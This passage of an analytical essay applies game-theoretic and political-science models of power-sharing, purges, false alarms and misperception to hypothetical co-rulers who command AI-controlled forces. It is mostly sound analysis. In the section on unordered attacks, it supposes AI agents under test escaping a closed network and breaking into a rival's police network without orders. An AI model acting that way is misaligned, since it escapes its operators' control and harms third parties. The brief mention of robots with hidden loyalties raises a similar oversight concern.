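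If Boix and Svolik are right, an accurate account of Adler's factories could do some of what a legislature does. If Timoneda is right, monitoring would help only if it showed Brandt that Adler had many supporters, and an AI system that reported few would encourage him to attack. Both explanations could be true, and a count of legislatures can't distinguish between them. Nor did anyone measure how much the members of those legislatures learned about their rulers. The data are therefore decent evidence that organised power-sharing and survival go together, but only indirect evidence that knowing more about a colleague reduces fear of him.

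### Moscow and Mexico City

The Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's main decision-making committee, was much closer in size to a group of co-rulers. Boix and Svolik's working paper describes two very different versions of it. From 1919 until Stalin's purges of 1936–38, and again after his death in 1953, members generally followed rules about membership, agendas and decisions. In between, the written rules hardly changed, but Stalin settled important matters with four to eight men he picked himself. They often met late at night, at a time and place he chose, and nobody kept a record.

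Boix and Svolik think that Stalin's power explains the change, and they point to two periods when that power slipped. The demands of the Second World War gave his associates some independence, which he took back afterwards through personal attacks on them. Then his health declined, and he was often away from Moscow between 1950 and 1952. The others, who were more nearly equal to one another, met without him 39 times in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952. They returned to regular procedures and set up committees with clear members, duties and agendas.

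That is good evidence that equality makes orderly meetings possible, but weaker evidence that orderly meetings keep rulers safe. By Boix and Svolik's own dating, the Politburo worked as a collective body throughout Stalin's rise to dominance, so whatever its members could see didn't stop him. In 1957 the revived Politburo gave its members enough information to notice that Nikita Khrushchev was acting increasingly on his own. Several suspected that he meant to eliminate them politically, and they tried to remove him but failed. Transparency had made the members more alarmed, perhaps with good reason, and led to the kind of move against a leader that it is supposed to prevent.

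Mexico is a more encouraging case. In the four decades after independence in 1821 it had more than 50 presidents, about one every nine months, and force still decided who governed long after that. In 1923 half the army joined a revolt against the president's choice of successor. After the assassination of Álvaro Obregón, who had dominated politics in the 1920s, no remaining strongman could easily seize power. Plutarco Elías Calles, the acting president, barred the leading generals from running for president and brought the main parties together in the National Revolutionary Party in 1929. About a quarter of the army rebelled, but Calles defeated them easily, and Mexico had no further insurrection of that kind. Under the party, which later became the Institutional Revolutionary Party, a new president took office every six years without violence.

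Boix and Svolik give part of the credit to a party in which the powerful could share information and state their demands. But the party also restricted presidents. A president had great influence over who succeeded him, but the successor had to be acceptable to the party bureaucracy, the unions and the state governments, and the president couldn't build a permanent following that might overturn the system. A rival who lost once could expect another chance within six years. Mexican politicians may have stopped shooting one another because they knew more about their colleagues, or because losing had become less dangerous. The case doesn't separate these explanations, and monitoring would provide only the knowledge.

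### What happens when the allies can't hit back

In Boix and Svolik's model the ruler shares the takings only because his allies might overthrow him, and no amount of transparency replaces that threat. The ruler in the earlier example, who valued next year's income at 80 per cent of this year's, behaves as follows as the chance of a successful rebellion changes:

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Allies can't check the accounts | Allies can check the accounts |
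|---|---|---|
| Above one half | He keeps his promise | He keeps his promise |
| Between one third and one half | He cheats | He keeps his promise |
| Below one third | He cheats | He cheats |

Transparency changes the outcome only in the middle row. In the bottom row, the ruler is robbing the allies, and transparency gives them an accurate account of how.

Whether a rebellion succeeds depends partly on how many of the ruler's allies have to join it. Suppose any government needs 60 per cent of all the power in the country. A ruler who has 20 per cent must recruit allies with another 40, and a rebellion succeeds once half of them desert. If he raises his own share to 35 per cent, he needs allies with only 25, and a rebellion succeeds only if four fifths of them desert.

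Each ally also has to guess what the others will do, as in Jervis's stag hunt, because allies are punished both for joining a failed rebellion and for staying loyal to a ruler who falls. Boix and Svolik assume that every ally hears privately, and slightly inaccurately, what a challenger would pay. Each joins if the offer they hear is above a minimum, which equals the fraction of allies a rebellion needs multiplied by the sum of the ruler's pay and the punishment for failure. If a rebellion needs half the allies, the ruler pays 0.5 and the punishment is 1, allies will desert for an offer above 0.75. If it needs four fifths of them, the offer has to be above 1.2.

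Boix and Svolik also looked for this condition in their data. They couldn't measure the balance of power inside each regime, so they used each country's exports, on the theory that a ruler who controls a single valuable product needs fewer allies. In any given year, a dictator with a highly diversified economy had about a 1 in 8 chance of creating a legislature where there was none. With a single export product, the chance was about 1 in 28. The end of the Cold War, when many dictators lost their foreign backers, roughly doubled the chance in single-product economies, from 3.6 to 6.9 per cent a year. Oil exports made no significant difference, although oil seems like the obvious example of wealth that a ruler can control without much help.

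AI-controlled forces could push a regime into the bottom row of the table, since a ruler with obedient robots needs less support from other people. He may also avoid having to sacrifice competence for loyalty, as dictators often have. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, list hiring loyalists for jobs that require competence as a common habit of dictators. An AI system might be both loyal and competent, which would strengthen the ruler who owned it and leave his colleagues less able to threaten him.

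Three co-rulers with separate forces start in a better position than Stalin's associates did. Brandt and Costa can threaten Adler as long as they can act together. But Boix and Svolik point out that people in a dictatorship have to discuss alternatives to the current leader in secret. If monitoring covered everyone, Brandt and Costa couldn't do that. Adler could read their first message and arrest one of them before the other replied. The surveillance that showed Brandt whether Adler was cheating would then also make it harder for Brandt to punish him.

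Brandt and Costa could avoid some of this difficulty by making the threat openly and in advance. If they announce that both will act as soon as the records show Adler hoarding robots, they won't need a secret conversation when it happens. Each would still have to believe that the other would act.

### Purges with nothing to hide

So far the rulers have had an information problem. Brandt couldn't tell that Adler had kept his promise, so showing Brandt the truth prevented a fight. In a commitment problem, by contrast, everyone knows the truth and would gain from an agreement, but someone will have a reason to break it later and can't bind himself to keep it.

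Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, models this problem with no secrets. Every ruler has a known amount of power. Any group with more than half of the total can remove everyone else, and the survivors can then do the same to one another. Each ruler wants above all to survive, and then to have as large a share of the remaining power as possible. Nobody can make a binding promise to spare anyone.

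In an example with three rulers, Adler has a power of 5, Brandt 4 and Costa 3. The total is 12, so it takes more than 6 to remove someone. None of them can do it alone, but any two can. If Brandt and Costa removed Adler, Brandt would have 4 of the remaining 7 and could then remove Costa alone. Costa can work this out, so he refuses when Brandt proposes it. If Adler proposes removing the third ruler to either Brandt or Costa, his partner would be the weaker of the two who remained, and refuses for the same reason. All three survive, even though none of them trusts the others.

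Two rulers would be worse off, because the stronger could remove the weaker unless they were exactly equal in strength. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

If a fourth ruler, Dorn, joins with a power of 10, the total rises to 22, and Adler, Brandt and Costa hold 12 of it, just over half. They can remove Dorn, and they know that the three of them will be stable afterwards. None of them would side with Dorn instead, because even in a group of three he would have more than half of the power and could remove his partners next. So they purge him, the strongest of the four, though he may have done nothing wrong. Full access to his messages, his forces and even his thoughts wouldn't save him, because his colleagues could be sure that he wishes them well today and still be unable to control what he does next year.

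Dorn could try to make himself less dangerous by destroying most of his forces. If he cut his power to 2, the total would be 14. Brandt, Costa and Dorn would together have 9, enough to remove Adler, and none of the three could remove the other two afterwards. Each would also have a larger share of power than in a group that kept Adler and dropped one of them. Dorn would therefore save himself by disarming, but the others would join him in purging Adler, who was safe before Dorn arrived.

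Information still has some value in a world like this. The peace among the original three depends on Costa knowing that Brandt is stronger than he is. If Brandt hid some of his robots and Costa estimated Brandt's power at 2.5 instead of 4, Costa would expect to be the stronger partner once Adler was gone. He might agree to the plot and learn only afterward that Brandt was stronger. Accurate monitoring would prevent this mistake, protecting both Costa and Adler.

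But a ruler may not have to hide his growing strength. Acemoglu and colleagues keep each player's power fixed, but the same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what could happen if it changed. Suppose Adler's power has risen to 6 and everyone can see that it will reach 8 next year, when he will have more than half the total and can remove both colleagues. Brandt and Costa could still stop him now, because together they have 7 out of 13. But Costa would then be alone with Brandt, who could remove him by 4 to 3. Since Costa faces removal by Brandt this year or by Adler next year, he has little reason to help Brandt, and Adler could become dominant even though both colleagues can see it happening.

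Brandt could solve this by giving Costa some of his robots until they had 3.5 each. Neither could then remove the other, and both would be safer for having acted against Adler. Brandt would hand over the robots before Costa had to rely on his promise, and monitoring would let Costa check that he had really done so. Costa would also have to be sure that the robots weren't secretly still loyal to Brandt, which the audits of hidden loyalties suggest is much harder to establish than their number.

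The model is deliberately simple. It adds up power as if drones, police and computer attacks were interchangeable, and in it purges always succeed and never harm the rulers who carry them out. But Costa's programs might go on damaging the country's networks after his death, which would give Brandt a reason to leave him alone however weak he looked. If attacking any colleague did the attacker enough harm, rulers could live together without binding promises.

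Boix and Svolik's model also has no court or binding promises, but a ruler who cheats has to face the allies he cheated, and that can be enough to keep him honest. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the victims never get a turn to respond. If Adler withholds robots in March, Brandt and Costa still have their forces in April, and clear evidence helps them decide whether to use them. If Adler has Brandt killed in March, the evidence can help only Costa, who must then decide whether he is strong enough to face Adler alone.

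## If monitoring is nearly perfect, can a rare error still start a conflict?

In the examples so far, a ruler who checked the facts got them right. A real monitoring system would sometimes be wrong, so its owner would have to decide how much to trust each alarm. Improving the system reduces the danger in some ways, but it also makes the remaining errors more believable.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky study this by changing the game of mistrust so that the rulers take turns and the second relies on a report of what the first did. Suppose Adler moves first. If he does something hostile, such as seizing one of Brandt's depots, Brandt's system always reports it correctly. If he does something peaceful, such as driving his drones across the city for repairs, the system reports it as hostile with probability π. Brandt then chooses his reply. The payoffs are the same as before, with g at 0.5 and l at 1,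 and each man initially believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is an aggressor.

### What one alarm does to trust

An alarm can come from an aggressor, which has a probability of 0.1, or from a peaceful Adler whom the system has misread, which has a probability of 0.9 × π. After an alarm, Brandt's mistrust is therefore:

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9π)

If the system misreads 5 per cent of peaceful acts, the chance that an alarm is correct is 0.1/0.145, or 69 per cent. Brandt will answer the alarm with hostility, because this is above the limit for a ruler replying to an alarm, which is still one third.

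The limit is different for a ruler who moves first. If Adler opens peacefully, he gets 1 from a normal Brandt who reads him correctly, and −l from an aggressor or from a Brandt who misreads him. If he opens with hostility, Brandt sees it and fights back, so Adler gets 0. The first-strike advantage g drops out because Adler can't catch Brandt off guard. He will open peacefully if his mistrust satisfies:

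m ≤ 1/(1 + l/(1 − π(1 + l)))

With l at 1, the limit approaches one half as errors become rare. Accurate monitoring therefore does help to keep the peace, since rulers who moved simultaneously could tolerate only one third. But it also makes an alarm much more damaging, as we can see from what Brandt does when it is his turn to move first:

| Chance that a peaceful act looks hostile | Brandt's mistrust after one alarm | Highest mistrust at which he opens peacefully | His next opening move |
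|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 38% | Peaceful |
| 5% | 69% | 47% | Hostile |
| 1% | 92% | 49% | Hostile |

Brandt is willing to overlook an alarm in the next round only if it came from the worst of the three systems. That system is still bad, because two peaceful rulers who used it would clash in the first round one time in five, compared with one time in a hundred for the best system.

If the game ended there, better monitoring would seem to help. Kydd (2007), in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, concluded that Cold War suspicion was mostly justified because the Soviet Union did not deserve trust. His one-shot model, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky report it, also suggests that tragic conflicts between two sides that want only safety are a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. The figures above are consistent with this. The share of first alarms that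 concern a peaceful colleague falls from 64 per cent when the system misreads 20 per cent of peaceful acts to 8 per cent when it misreads 1 per cent.

Even in a single round, though, a more accurate system doesn't always help. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit James Fearon with the observation that, under some conditions, moderately accurate signals are the worst. With the values used here, Brandt ignores alarms if the system misreads more than about 22 per cent of peaceful acts, because his mistrust after an alarm stays below one third. Two peaceful rulers then never fight. If the error rate falls to 20 per cent, Brandt starts acting on alarms, and they fight one time in five. But if Brandt ignores alarms, he also does nothing about a real aggressor.

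### An error that only one ruler sees

Co-rulers meet again after a false alarm, so Acemoglu and Wolitzky repeat the game, with the two sides taking turns moving first. They assume that neither ruler's character changes, that errors in different rounds are unrelated, and that each ruler cares only about the current round. Hostile acts, such as seizing a depot or cutting off a network, also have to be survivable.

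Suppose that Adler and Brandt are both peaceful, that their systems misread 5 per cent of peaceful acts, and that neither knows what the other's system has reported. A single error in the first round has the following consequences:

1. Adler moves peacefully, but Brandt's system reports an attack. Brandt's mistrust rises from 10 to 69 per cent and he hits back.
2. Brandt moves first. His mistrust is above 47 per cent, so he acts with hostility, and Adler's system reports this correctly. Adler can think of three explanations. Brandt may be an aggressor (0.1). He may be a peaceful man who misread Adler in the first round (0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045). Or he may have moved peacefully just now, and Adler's own system may be wrong (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.043). Adler's mistrust rises to 0.1/0.188, or 53 per cent.
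3. Adler moves first. As 53 per cent is also above the limit, he acts with hostility. Brandt learns nothing from this, because he knows that even a peaceful Adler would now do the same. His mistrust stays at 69 per cent.
4. Brandt is hostile again, Adler learns nothing either, and the two of them continue like this for good.

Brandt reasonably believed his system, and Adler reasonably concluded that a colleague who attacked him was probably an aggressor. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, the conflict started with Brandt's misperception and became permanent because of Adler's misunderstanding, since he couldn't tell that Brandt was reacting to a false report.

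Adler doesn't work this out from Brandt's retaliation in the first round because the model assumes that he doesn't see it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that dropping this assumption makes no substantial difference. If Adler saw the retaliation, he would know that Brandt had either misread him or was an aggressor. With these numbers, he would put the chance of an aggressor at 69 per cent, which would alarm him even more than the 53 per cent did.

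A less accurate system can keep one error from trapping both rulers. If both systems misread 10 per cent of peaceful acts, Brandt still turns hostile after the first alarm, because his mistrust reaches 53 per cent, above the limit of 44. But Adler's mistrust then rises only to 37 per cent, because errors are common enough to explain what he has seen, so he tries another peaceful move. With the values used here, one early error is enough to trap both rulers only if the error rate is below about 6.6 per cent.

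Below that point, further improvement does make the trap less likely. Only an error in the first round causes it, so 5 per cent of peaceful pairs fall into it at the higher error rate and 1 per cent at the lower. With three pairs of rulers playing separately, the chance that at least one pair would get stuck is about 14 per cent and 3 per cent respectively. An error in a nearly perfect system can still start a permanent conflict, but this will seldom happen.

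This result probably understates the danger after the first round. Aggressors in the model never act peacefully, so once Brandt has correctly read one peaceful act by Adler, he is certain that Adler is not an aggressor, and no later alarm can change his mind. Real plotters, however, behave well until they are ready, so Brandt could watch Adler act peacefully for ten years and still think that an alarm this morning meant Adler had been waiting for his chance.

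### An error that both rulers see

Now suppose that Adler receives a copy of every report that Brandt's system makes about him, and Brandt knows this. The same error occurs in the first round. Brandt's mistrust still rises to 69 per cent, and he is still hostile in the second round, but Adler has seen the false alarm and knows that even a peaceful Brandt would respond to it this way. Adler's mistrust therefore stays at 10 per cent, and he moves peacefully again in the third round.

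Brandt's system has a 95 per cent chance of reading this move correctly. If it does, Brandt learns that Adler is not an aggressor, and the conflict ends once Adler also correctly reads a peaceful act by Brandt. If the system makes another error, Adler sees that too and tries again in the fifth round. The chance of it misreading both moves is one in 400. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two peaceful players with shared reports eventually reach a lasting peace with probability 1, as long as their initial mistrust is low enough for the first mover to open peacefully.

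Secret surveillance is an extreme version of the case where only one ruler sees the error. Adler doesn't know what Brandt's system reported, and he may not even know that the system exists. But even if Brandt monitors him openly, Adler still won't know what the system reported if Brandt keeps the analysis to himself. Both men could watch the same film of drones crossing the city, while Adler's system classifies the flight as a trip to the repair shop and Brandt's classifies it as preparation for an attack. Adler would need to see the alarm as well as the film for the good result to occur.

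Acemoglu and Wolitzky think it is usually unrealistic to assume that one country can observe another's misperceptions, because these depend so much on subjective interpretation. AI might make this somewhat easier. An intelligence officer's growing unease leaves no record, but an AI system's assessment is text or a score that Brandt could send to Adler. If both rulers used the same model, Adler could also run it on his own movements to estimate how they looked to Brandt. Neither method would show Adler how Brandt himself interpreted the report, which might depend on how tired he was or whether he had just argued with Costa.

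There is a little evidence that overhearing people can increase hostility. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite work by Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues on Croatian villages that happened to receive Serbian radio in the late 2000s. The villagers heard nationalist programmes made for a Serbian audience, and they voted more for extreme Croatian nationalist parties and put up more anti-Serbian graffiti. They were ordinary citizens listening to broadcasts, so this is only weak evidence about rulers who read each other's messages. But Brandt, too, will say things to his own police officers that he doesn't mean Adler to hear, and if Adler listens in secret, Brandt can't explain them.

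Sharing the alarms works only if both rulers survive the first error. If Brandt responds to a false alarm by killing Adler, the game ends after one round, and it makes no difference whether Adler could see Brandt's report. A shared alarm could still help if Brandt had to wait an hour before acting on it, since Adler could use that hour to show him the repair shop. But Brandt may not think he has an hour if he fears a cyber attack that takes seconds.

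The proof also depends on errors in different rounds being unrelated. A tired human analyst may misread the drones on Monday and get them right on Tuesday, but an AI system that mistakes a trip to the repair shop for an attack will probably do so every time the drones need repairs. Adler would have to do something quite different to show Brandt that he isn't attacking, though he would at least know what to avoid if he could see the alarms.

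### Can rulers get out of the trap?

The permanence of the trap depends heavily on the assumption that the rulers care only about the current round. Acemoglu and Wolitzky adopt it to keep the players from experimenting. But an experiment would be quite cheap for Adler, at least with the payoffs used here. Suppose he is stuck with a mistrust of 53 per cent and tries one peaceful move:

- There is a 44 per cent chance that Brandt is peaceful and reads the move correctly, in which case Adler gets 1.
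- There is a 56 per cent chance that Brandt is an aggressor or misreads the move, in which case Adler gets −1.

He would lose about 0.11 on average, whereas staying hostile would get him 0. But he would also have a 44 per cent chance of ending the conflict, after which each round would be worth close to 1. He should try it if he gives the next round at least a third of the weight of this one. Most rulers are surely that patient, so two of them would be unlikely to stay in this trap for ever.

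*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a more general version of this argument. Some scholars hold that peaceful states should always be able to find a cooperative gesture that gives up enough to be credible but not so much that it is too dangerous to make. Others, known as offensive realists, think that states have to assume the worst about each other, which leads even peaceful ones into conflict. Yoder and Haynes note that there has been little empirical work on the question.

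Acemoglu and Wolitzky also think leaders can break a cycle of conflict by taking a longer view or by doing something that is hard to misread. They give the example of Nelson Mandela at the 1995 Rugby World Cup. Many white South Africans feared what would follow the end of apartheid. Mandela wore the jersey of the national team, which people had associated with the old regime, and presented the trophy to the team's Afrikaner captain. Millions of people could see the gesture, and it was hard to interpret as a threat.

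Mandela could safely be generous because he was already president and a jersey gave nobody a weapon. Adler might make a similar gesture by returning a depot to Brandt in front of Costa. That would be hard to mistake for an attack, but it would make Brandt stronger if he really is an aggressor. The calculation above also assumes that Adler loses only 1 if a gesture fails. If he could lose his life, patience alone won't be enough reason for him to try.

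### Short memories

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider players who remember only what the other side did the last time it moved first. These players represent groups whose members are replaced over time, so each generation knows whether there is a conflict but not how it began. A new police chief who inherits a feud with the army would be in a similar position. As before, neither side can see what the other's system has reported.

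Short memories prevent permanent conflict in this model. Suppose the error rate is 5 per cent. A player who is under attack after one round has a mistrust of 69 per cent. After two rounds, there have been two chances for an error to start the conflict, so he is less sure that his opponent is to blame, and his mistrust is only 53 per cent. After three rounds it is 44 per cent, which is below the limit, so in the fourth round he tries peace whatever has happened. Then the process starts again.

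As errors become rarer, this recovery takes longer. At 1 per cent it takes 12 rounds before a conflict looks enough like an accident for someone to risk a peaceful move, and at 0.1 per cent it takes 118. Fewer conflicts begin, but each lasts longer. The share of rounds in which at least one of two peaceful players acts with hostility changes surprisingly little:

| Error rate | Rounds between fresh starts | Share of rounds with hostility |
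|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 9.7% |
| 1% | 12 | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 118 | 5.7% |

However accurate the system becomes, the share of time spent in conflict never falls much below 5.7 per cent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove more generally that the long-run share doesn't approach zero as the error rate does. They contrast this result with Kydd's conclusion that better information makes tragic conflicts rare. The two results are compatible because Kydd counts conflicts in a game played once, while Acemoglu and Wolitzky count the time players spend in conflict when each round affects the next.

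Lowering the initial mistrust would help much more than another improvement in accuracy. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, reducing initial mistrust from 10 per cent to 2 per cent cuts the share of hostile rounds from 5.7 per cent to about 1 per cent. A ruler who wanted to calm his fellow rulers might do better to spend money on making himself less suspect in the first place than on slightly more accurate monitoring.

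Better memories would also reduce conflict on average, and AI archives could give rulers very long ones. Players who remember everything get stuck in conflict only if the first reading is wrong. At an error rate of 1 per cent, one pair in a hundred fights for ever and the rest eventually settle down. That is less conflict overall than if every pair fought 6.3 per cent of the time.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer Colombia as an example of such cycles. Its Liberals and Conservatives fought a civil war in 1851, another in 1854 and five more by 1902. After four fairly peaceful decades, violence returned in the 1940s and led to another long war, which ended with a power-sharing agreement in 1957. Hard-liners negotiated that agreement, so a change of heart doesn't seem to explain it. But the Conservatives also feared that the Liberals were becoming popular enough to exclude them from power permanently,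 a commitment problem that accurate information would not have solved. The history is consistent with the model, but it doesn't show that misreading caused the wars.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

So far a false alarm has meant that Brandt's system reported a hostile act when there was none. But the system could also correctly detect an attack that Adler didn't want, and Brandt could wrongly blame him for it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky count it as a misperception if a junior Athenian commander acts more aggressively than Athens wanted and Sparta takes this for Athenian policy. Something similar happened in Colombia in 1948. After the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, mobs rioted across Bogotá, and the Conservatives interpreted the unrest as a move against them by the Liberals.

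An AI system could cause the same confusion with no junior commander involved. Suppose Adler is testing new AI agents on a closed network, and some of them escape and break into Brandt's police network. Adler didn't order this, and his staff take a week to discover that his agents were responsible.

Brandt might trace the attack to Adler's machines within hours and demand an explanation. Adler would deny it, and for the rest of that week he would believe his denial was true. But Brandt would have solid evidence of the attack, so the denial would look like a lie.

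Unauthorised acts also limit what better monitoring can achieve. Suppose Brandt's system misreads 1 per cent of Adler's peaceful acts, and in another 4 per cent of rounds Adler chooses peace but his AI attacks anyway. Adler then looks hostile about 5 per cent of the time when he has chosen peace, and flawless monitoring would reduce that only to 4 per cent. If Brandt accounts for both problems, his mistrust after one alarm should be 69 per cent. If he counts only his own system's errors, it will be 92 per cent. He may easily make that mistake, because he can test his own system every day but has no good way to find out how often Adler's AI disobeys.

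Adler could show Brandt the complete log of his orders, which would contain no order to attack. This would help somewhat, but an aggressor who kept his orders vague could produce the same log. If accidents are common, a ruler who attacks on purpose can plausibly claim that it was an accident.

In another of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's models, a deterrence game, the first player has no fear of the second but would like to gain at his expense, and only the threat of retaliation holds him back. He can't attack all the time, because the defender would then believe every alarm and fight back. But if he never attacked, the defender would dismiss every alarm as an error, and an attack would succeed. He therefore attacks just often enough to leave the defender undecided about whether to retaliate. With Brandt as the defender and the same values of g and l, Adler would attack in 9 per cent of rounds if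 20 per cent of peaceful acts looked hostile, in 2.4 per cent if 5 per cent did, and in 0.5 per cent if 1 per cent did. Greater accuracy therefore helps against a colleague like this in the simple version of the game, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that it doesn't always reduce attacks when the defender's signal can take three or more values.

Brandt could also announce a fixed threshold and promise to retaliate whenever a reading exceeds it, whoever or whatever gave the order. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe conditions under which such a threshold can deter aggressive claims with little risk of conflict. Both players must be patient, very high readings must be strong evidence of aggression, and both players must see the reading. If only Brandt sees it, he will be tempted to ignore a high one, because he expects the threshold to have deterred Adler and assumes the reading was bad luck. Adler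 can foresee this, so he has little reason to respect the threshold.

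## What should a ruler conclude from finding a rival's contingency plan?

A monitoring system can be completely accurate and still leave a ruler unsure what he has found. Suppose Adler's system finds a forty-page document on a police server describing how Brandt's officers would jam the drones around Adler's house, occupy his depots and hold him in custody. Brandt has signed it, and Adler is satisfied that it is genuine, although that can be hard to establish.

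The document is a contingency plan, which sets out how to act against someone if certain events occur. Brandt would need one to take over, but he would also want one if he only wanted to be left alone, in case Adler attacked him. The steps would be much the same, because jamming a drone works the same way whoever started the fight. He might plan to strike first even in self-defence, if he thought he couldn't survive Adler's first blow. *Tribalism Among Nations* (Wright, 2021) quotes Jervis's remark that states seeking the ability to defend themselves get "too much and too little". They get too much because they can then also attack, and a plan written for defence can likewise be used to attack.

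A plan is also different from an intention. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) defined a state's intentions as the ways it feels it will act in a wide range of future situations. He noted that these usually aren't specific, well-developed plans, and that people may not know what they would do. Brandt could have signed the plan two years ago and forgotten it, and he could decide tomorrow to attack Adler without one.

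### How much does a plan prove?

Before the discovery, Adler thought there was a 20 per cent chance that Brandt was an aggressor. An aggressor would almost certainly keep a plan like this, so we can treat that as a certainty. The harder question is how many defensive rulers, who would attack only out of fear, would keep one too. If 90 per cent of them would, Adler's mistrust after finding the plan is:

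0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 22%

A ruler who finds a rival's contingency plan learns almost nothing if he believes that nearly all defensive rulers would keep one. But if he believes that only 30 per cent of them would, finding the same plan raises his mistrust to 45 per cent, well above the one third at which peace can still hold in the simple game between the two rulers.

| Share of defensive rulers Adler thinks would keep such a plan | His mistrust after finding one |
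|---|---|
| 90% | 22% |
| 70% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 30% | 45% |
| 10% | 71% |

Peace therefore depends on whether Adler thinks more or fewer than half of peaceful rulers keep plans against their colleagues. He can easily be wrong. Suppose the true figure is 90 per cent and he believes it is 30. If he had a hundred colleagues like Brandt, 20 of them aggressors, he would find plans kept by all 20 and by 72 of the 80 peaceful ones. He would then have reason to attack 92 people, most of whom meant him no harm. A better monitoring system wouldn't help, since this one has already found every plan.

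Adler can easily get some evidence from his own safe. He considers himself a defensive ruler, and he very probably has a plan for dealing with Brandt. Suppose he starts with no idea what share of defensive rulers have such plans and treats every percentage from 0 to 100 as equally likely. His best estimate is then a half, which is exactly at the limit. If he counts himself as one example, the standard calculation raises the estimate to two thirds. One example is weak evidence, but it leaves his mistrust of Brandt after the discovery at only 27 per cent, which is low enough to keep the peace.

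Adler could also go wrong by counting the same evidence several times. A monitoring system that has found one plan will probably also find earlier drafts, a budget for the jammers and a slide presentation. Suppose Adler correctly believes that 90 per cent of peaceful rulers would keep a plan, but treats each new document as a separate discovery. Seven documents would then raise his mistrust above one third, and ten would raise it to 42 per cent. But if anyone who keeps a plan also keeps the related documents, all ten together should leave it at 22 per cent. Jervis similarly warned that many events give less independent support to a decision-maker's picture of the world than he realises.

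### Why people get the number wrong

Jervis's essay sets out 14 hypotheses about how decision-makers misread one another, and several suggest that Adler's estimate will be too low. The first is that people fit new information into what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in the belief. Jervis cited an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman in which people took longer to recognise playing cards of the wrong colour, such as black diamonds, than normal cards, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones at first. Adler will probably take the plan as proof if he already suspects Brandt, but may barely look at it if he trusts him.

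Jervis didn't think this was necessarily irrational. Nobody can interpret facts without some theory, and a theory that has explained a great deal shouldn't be dropped at the first fact that doesn't fit. He pointed out that Churchill fitted each Nazi action into his beliefs about Hitler, just as Chamberlain did. Churchill interpreted those actions correctly because he started with accurate beliefs, though he was no more open-minded than the people who were wrong. So Adler can't rely on an open mind alone, and a suspicious person is sometimes correct.

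Still, Jervis thought that people more often err by clinging to a belief than by giving it up too easily. He also suggested that they can more easily fit contradictory information into an existing belief when it arrives in small pieces than when it arrives all at once. If a continuously running system sends Adler one mildly reassuring item about Brandt every morning, he can explain each one away. The same items in one annual report might change his mind. A trusting ruler could miss a real plot in the same way if it came to light one small piece at a time.

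Another hypothesis is that people see others' behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. An outsider usually sees the finished policy and misses the bargaining, confusion and disobedience behind it. Brandt's plan may exist because a deputy wanted a bigger budget for jammers, and Brandt may have signed it along with thirty other papers. Adler knows his own office works like this, but Jervis observed that people construct a tidy, rational explanation for another government's policy even when they know such an explanation wouldn't fit their own.

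Adler may also repeat Acheson's mistake about China in 1950 and assume that Brandt knows Adler is harmless, in which case he would conclude that Brandt can't have written the plan out of fear. This may be the most likely source of the 30 per cent. Adler would be estimating how many peaceful rulers keep plans against a colleague they know to be harmless, but Brandt doesn't know that Adler is harmless.

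Other people's messages are also easy to misread because the reader lacks the writer's background knowledge. On 27 November 1941, Washington warned General Short at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside. Short, who was mainly worried about sabotage, thought that was what the warning meant. He misunderstood a message from his own side that was meant to inform him, whereas Brandt's plan was not even written for Adler to read. Jervis added that people who have worked on a plan for a long time tend to think its meaning is obvious. If Brandt's staff spent weeks agreeing to use the plan only after Adler fired first, they may not have bothered to write that down.

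Jervis offered these ideas as hypotheses and illustrated them with cases he chose, so they are not tested laws. He also warned that states are not individuals and that psychology should be applied to organisations only with great care. That warning matters less for three people who know one another, although each still relies on staff, and now on AI systems, for information.

### Where the two explanations part

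In 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and felt their prediction had come true when the ships took a course that fitted it. But the course also fitted an invasion of Norway, which is what the Germans were carrying out. Jervis faulted the British and the Norwegians only for being a bit too confident, because the evidence so far fitted both explanations.

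Jervis applied the same reasoning to Hitler. As long as Hitler demanded only areas where ethnic Germans lived, his demands fitted either an aim to unite all Germans or an aim to expand without limit. The takeover of Czechoslovakia fitted only the second and convinced the appeasers that they had to stop him. Jervis wondered what would have happened if Hitler had made his demands on Poland before taking over Czechoslovakia. Both explanations would still have fitted equally well, and Britain might have misread him for longer.

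Most of Brandt's plan, including the alarming pages on jamming drones and occupying depots, fits both a frightened Brandt and an ambitious one. Adler should look for pages that a defender wouldn't need, such as a date, a list of new ministers, or instructions to arrest Costa the same night. Suppose that half of aggressors' plans contain a date and only 5 per cent of defenders' plans do. Finding a date in one line of an appendix would then raise the chance Adler gives to Brandt being an aggressor from 22 per cent to about 74, a far bigger change than the other thirty-nine pages would justify.

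Jervis advised decision-makers to work out before events what evidence would count for and against their theories. Before opening any of Brandt's files, Adler could write down which discoveries would alarm him and which wouldn't. This would make it harder for him to decide afterwards that whatever he found was decisive. He would still have trouble telling a defender who planned to strike first from an aggressor, since the defender's plan might well contain a date too.

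Jervis's first book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), gives another way to think about such evidence. Booth and Wheeler, in the tribute edited by Immerman and colleagues, report that he described its driving idea as "why should we believe anything?" The book distinguishes signals from indices. A signal, such as a promise or a diplomatic note, gets its meaning from a shared understanding, and a liar can send one as easily as an honest person. An index is something observers think is hard to fake because they believe it is tied to a person's real strength or aims.

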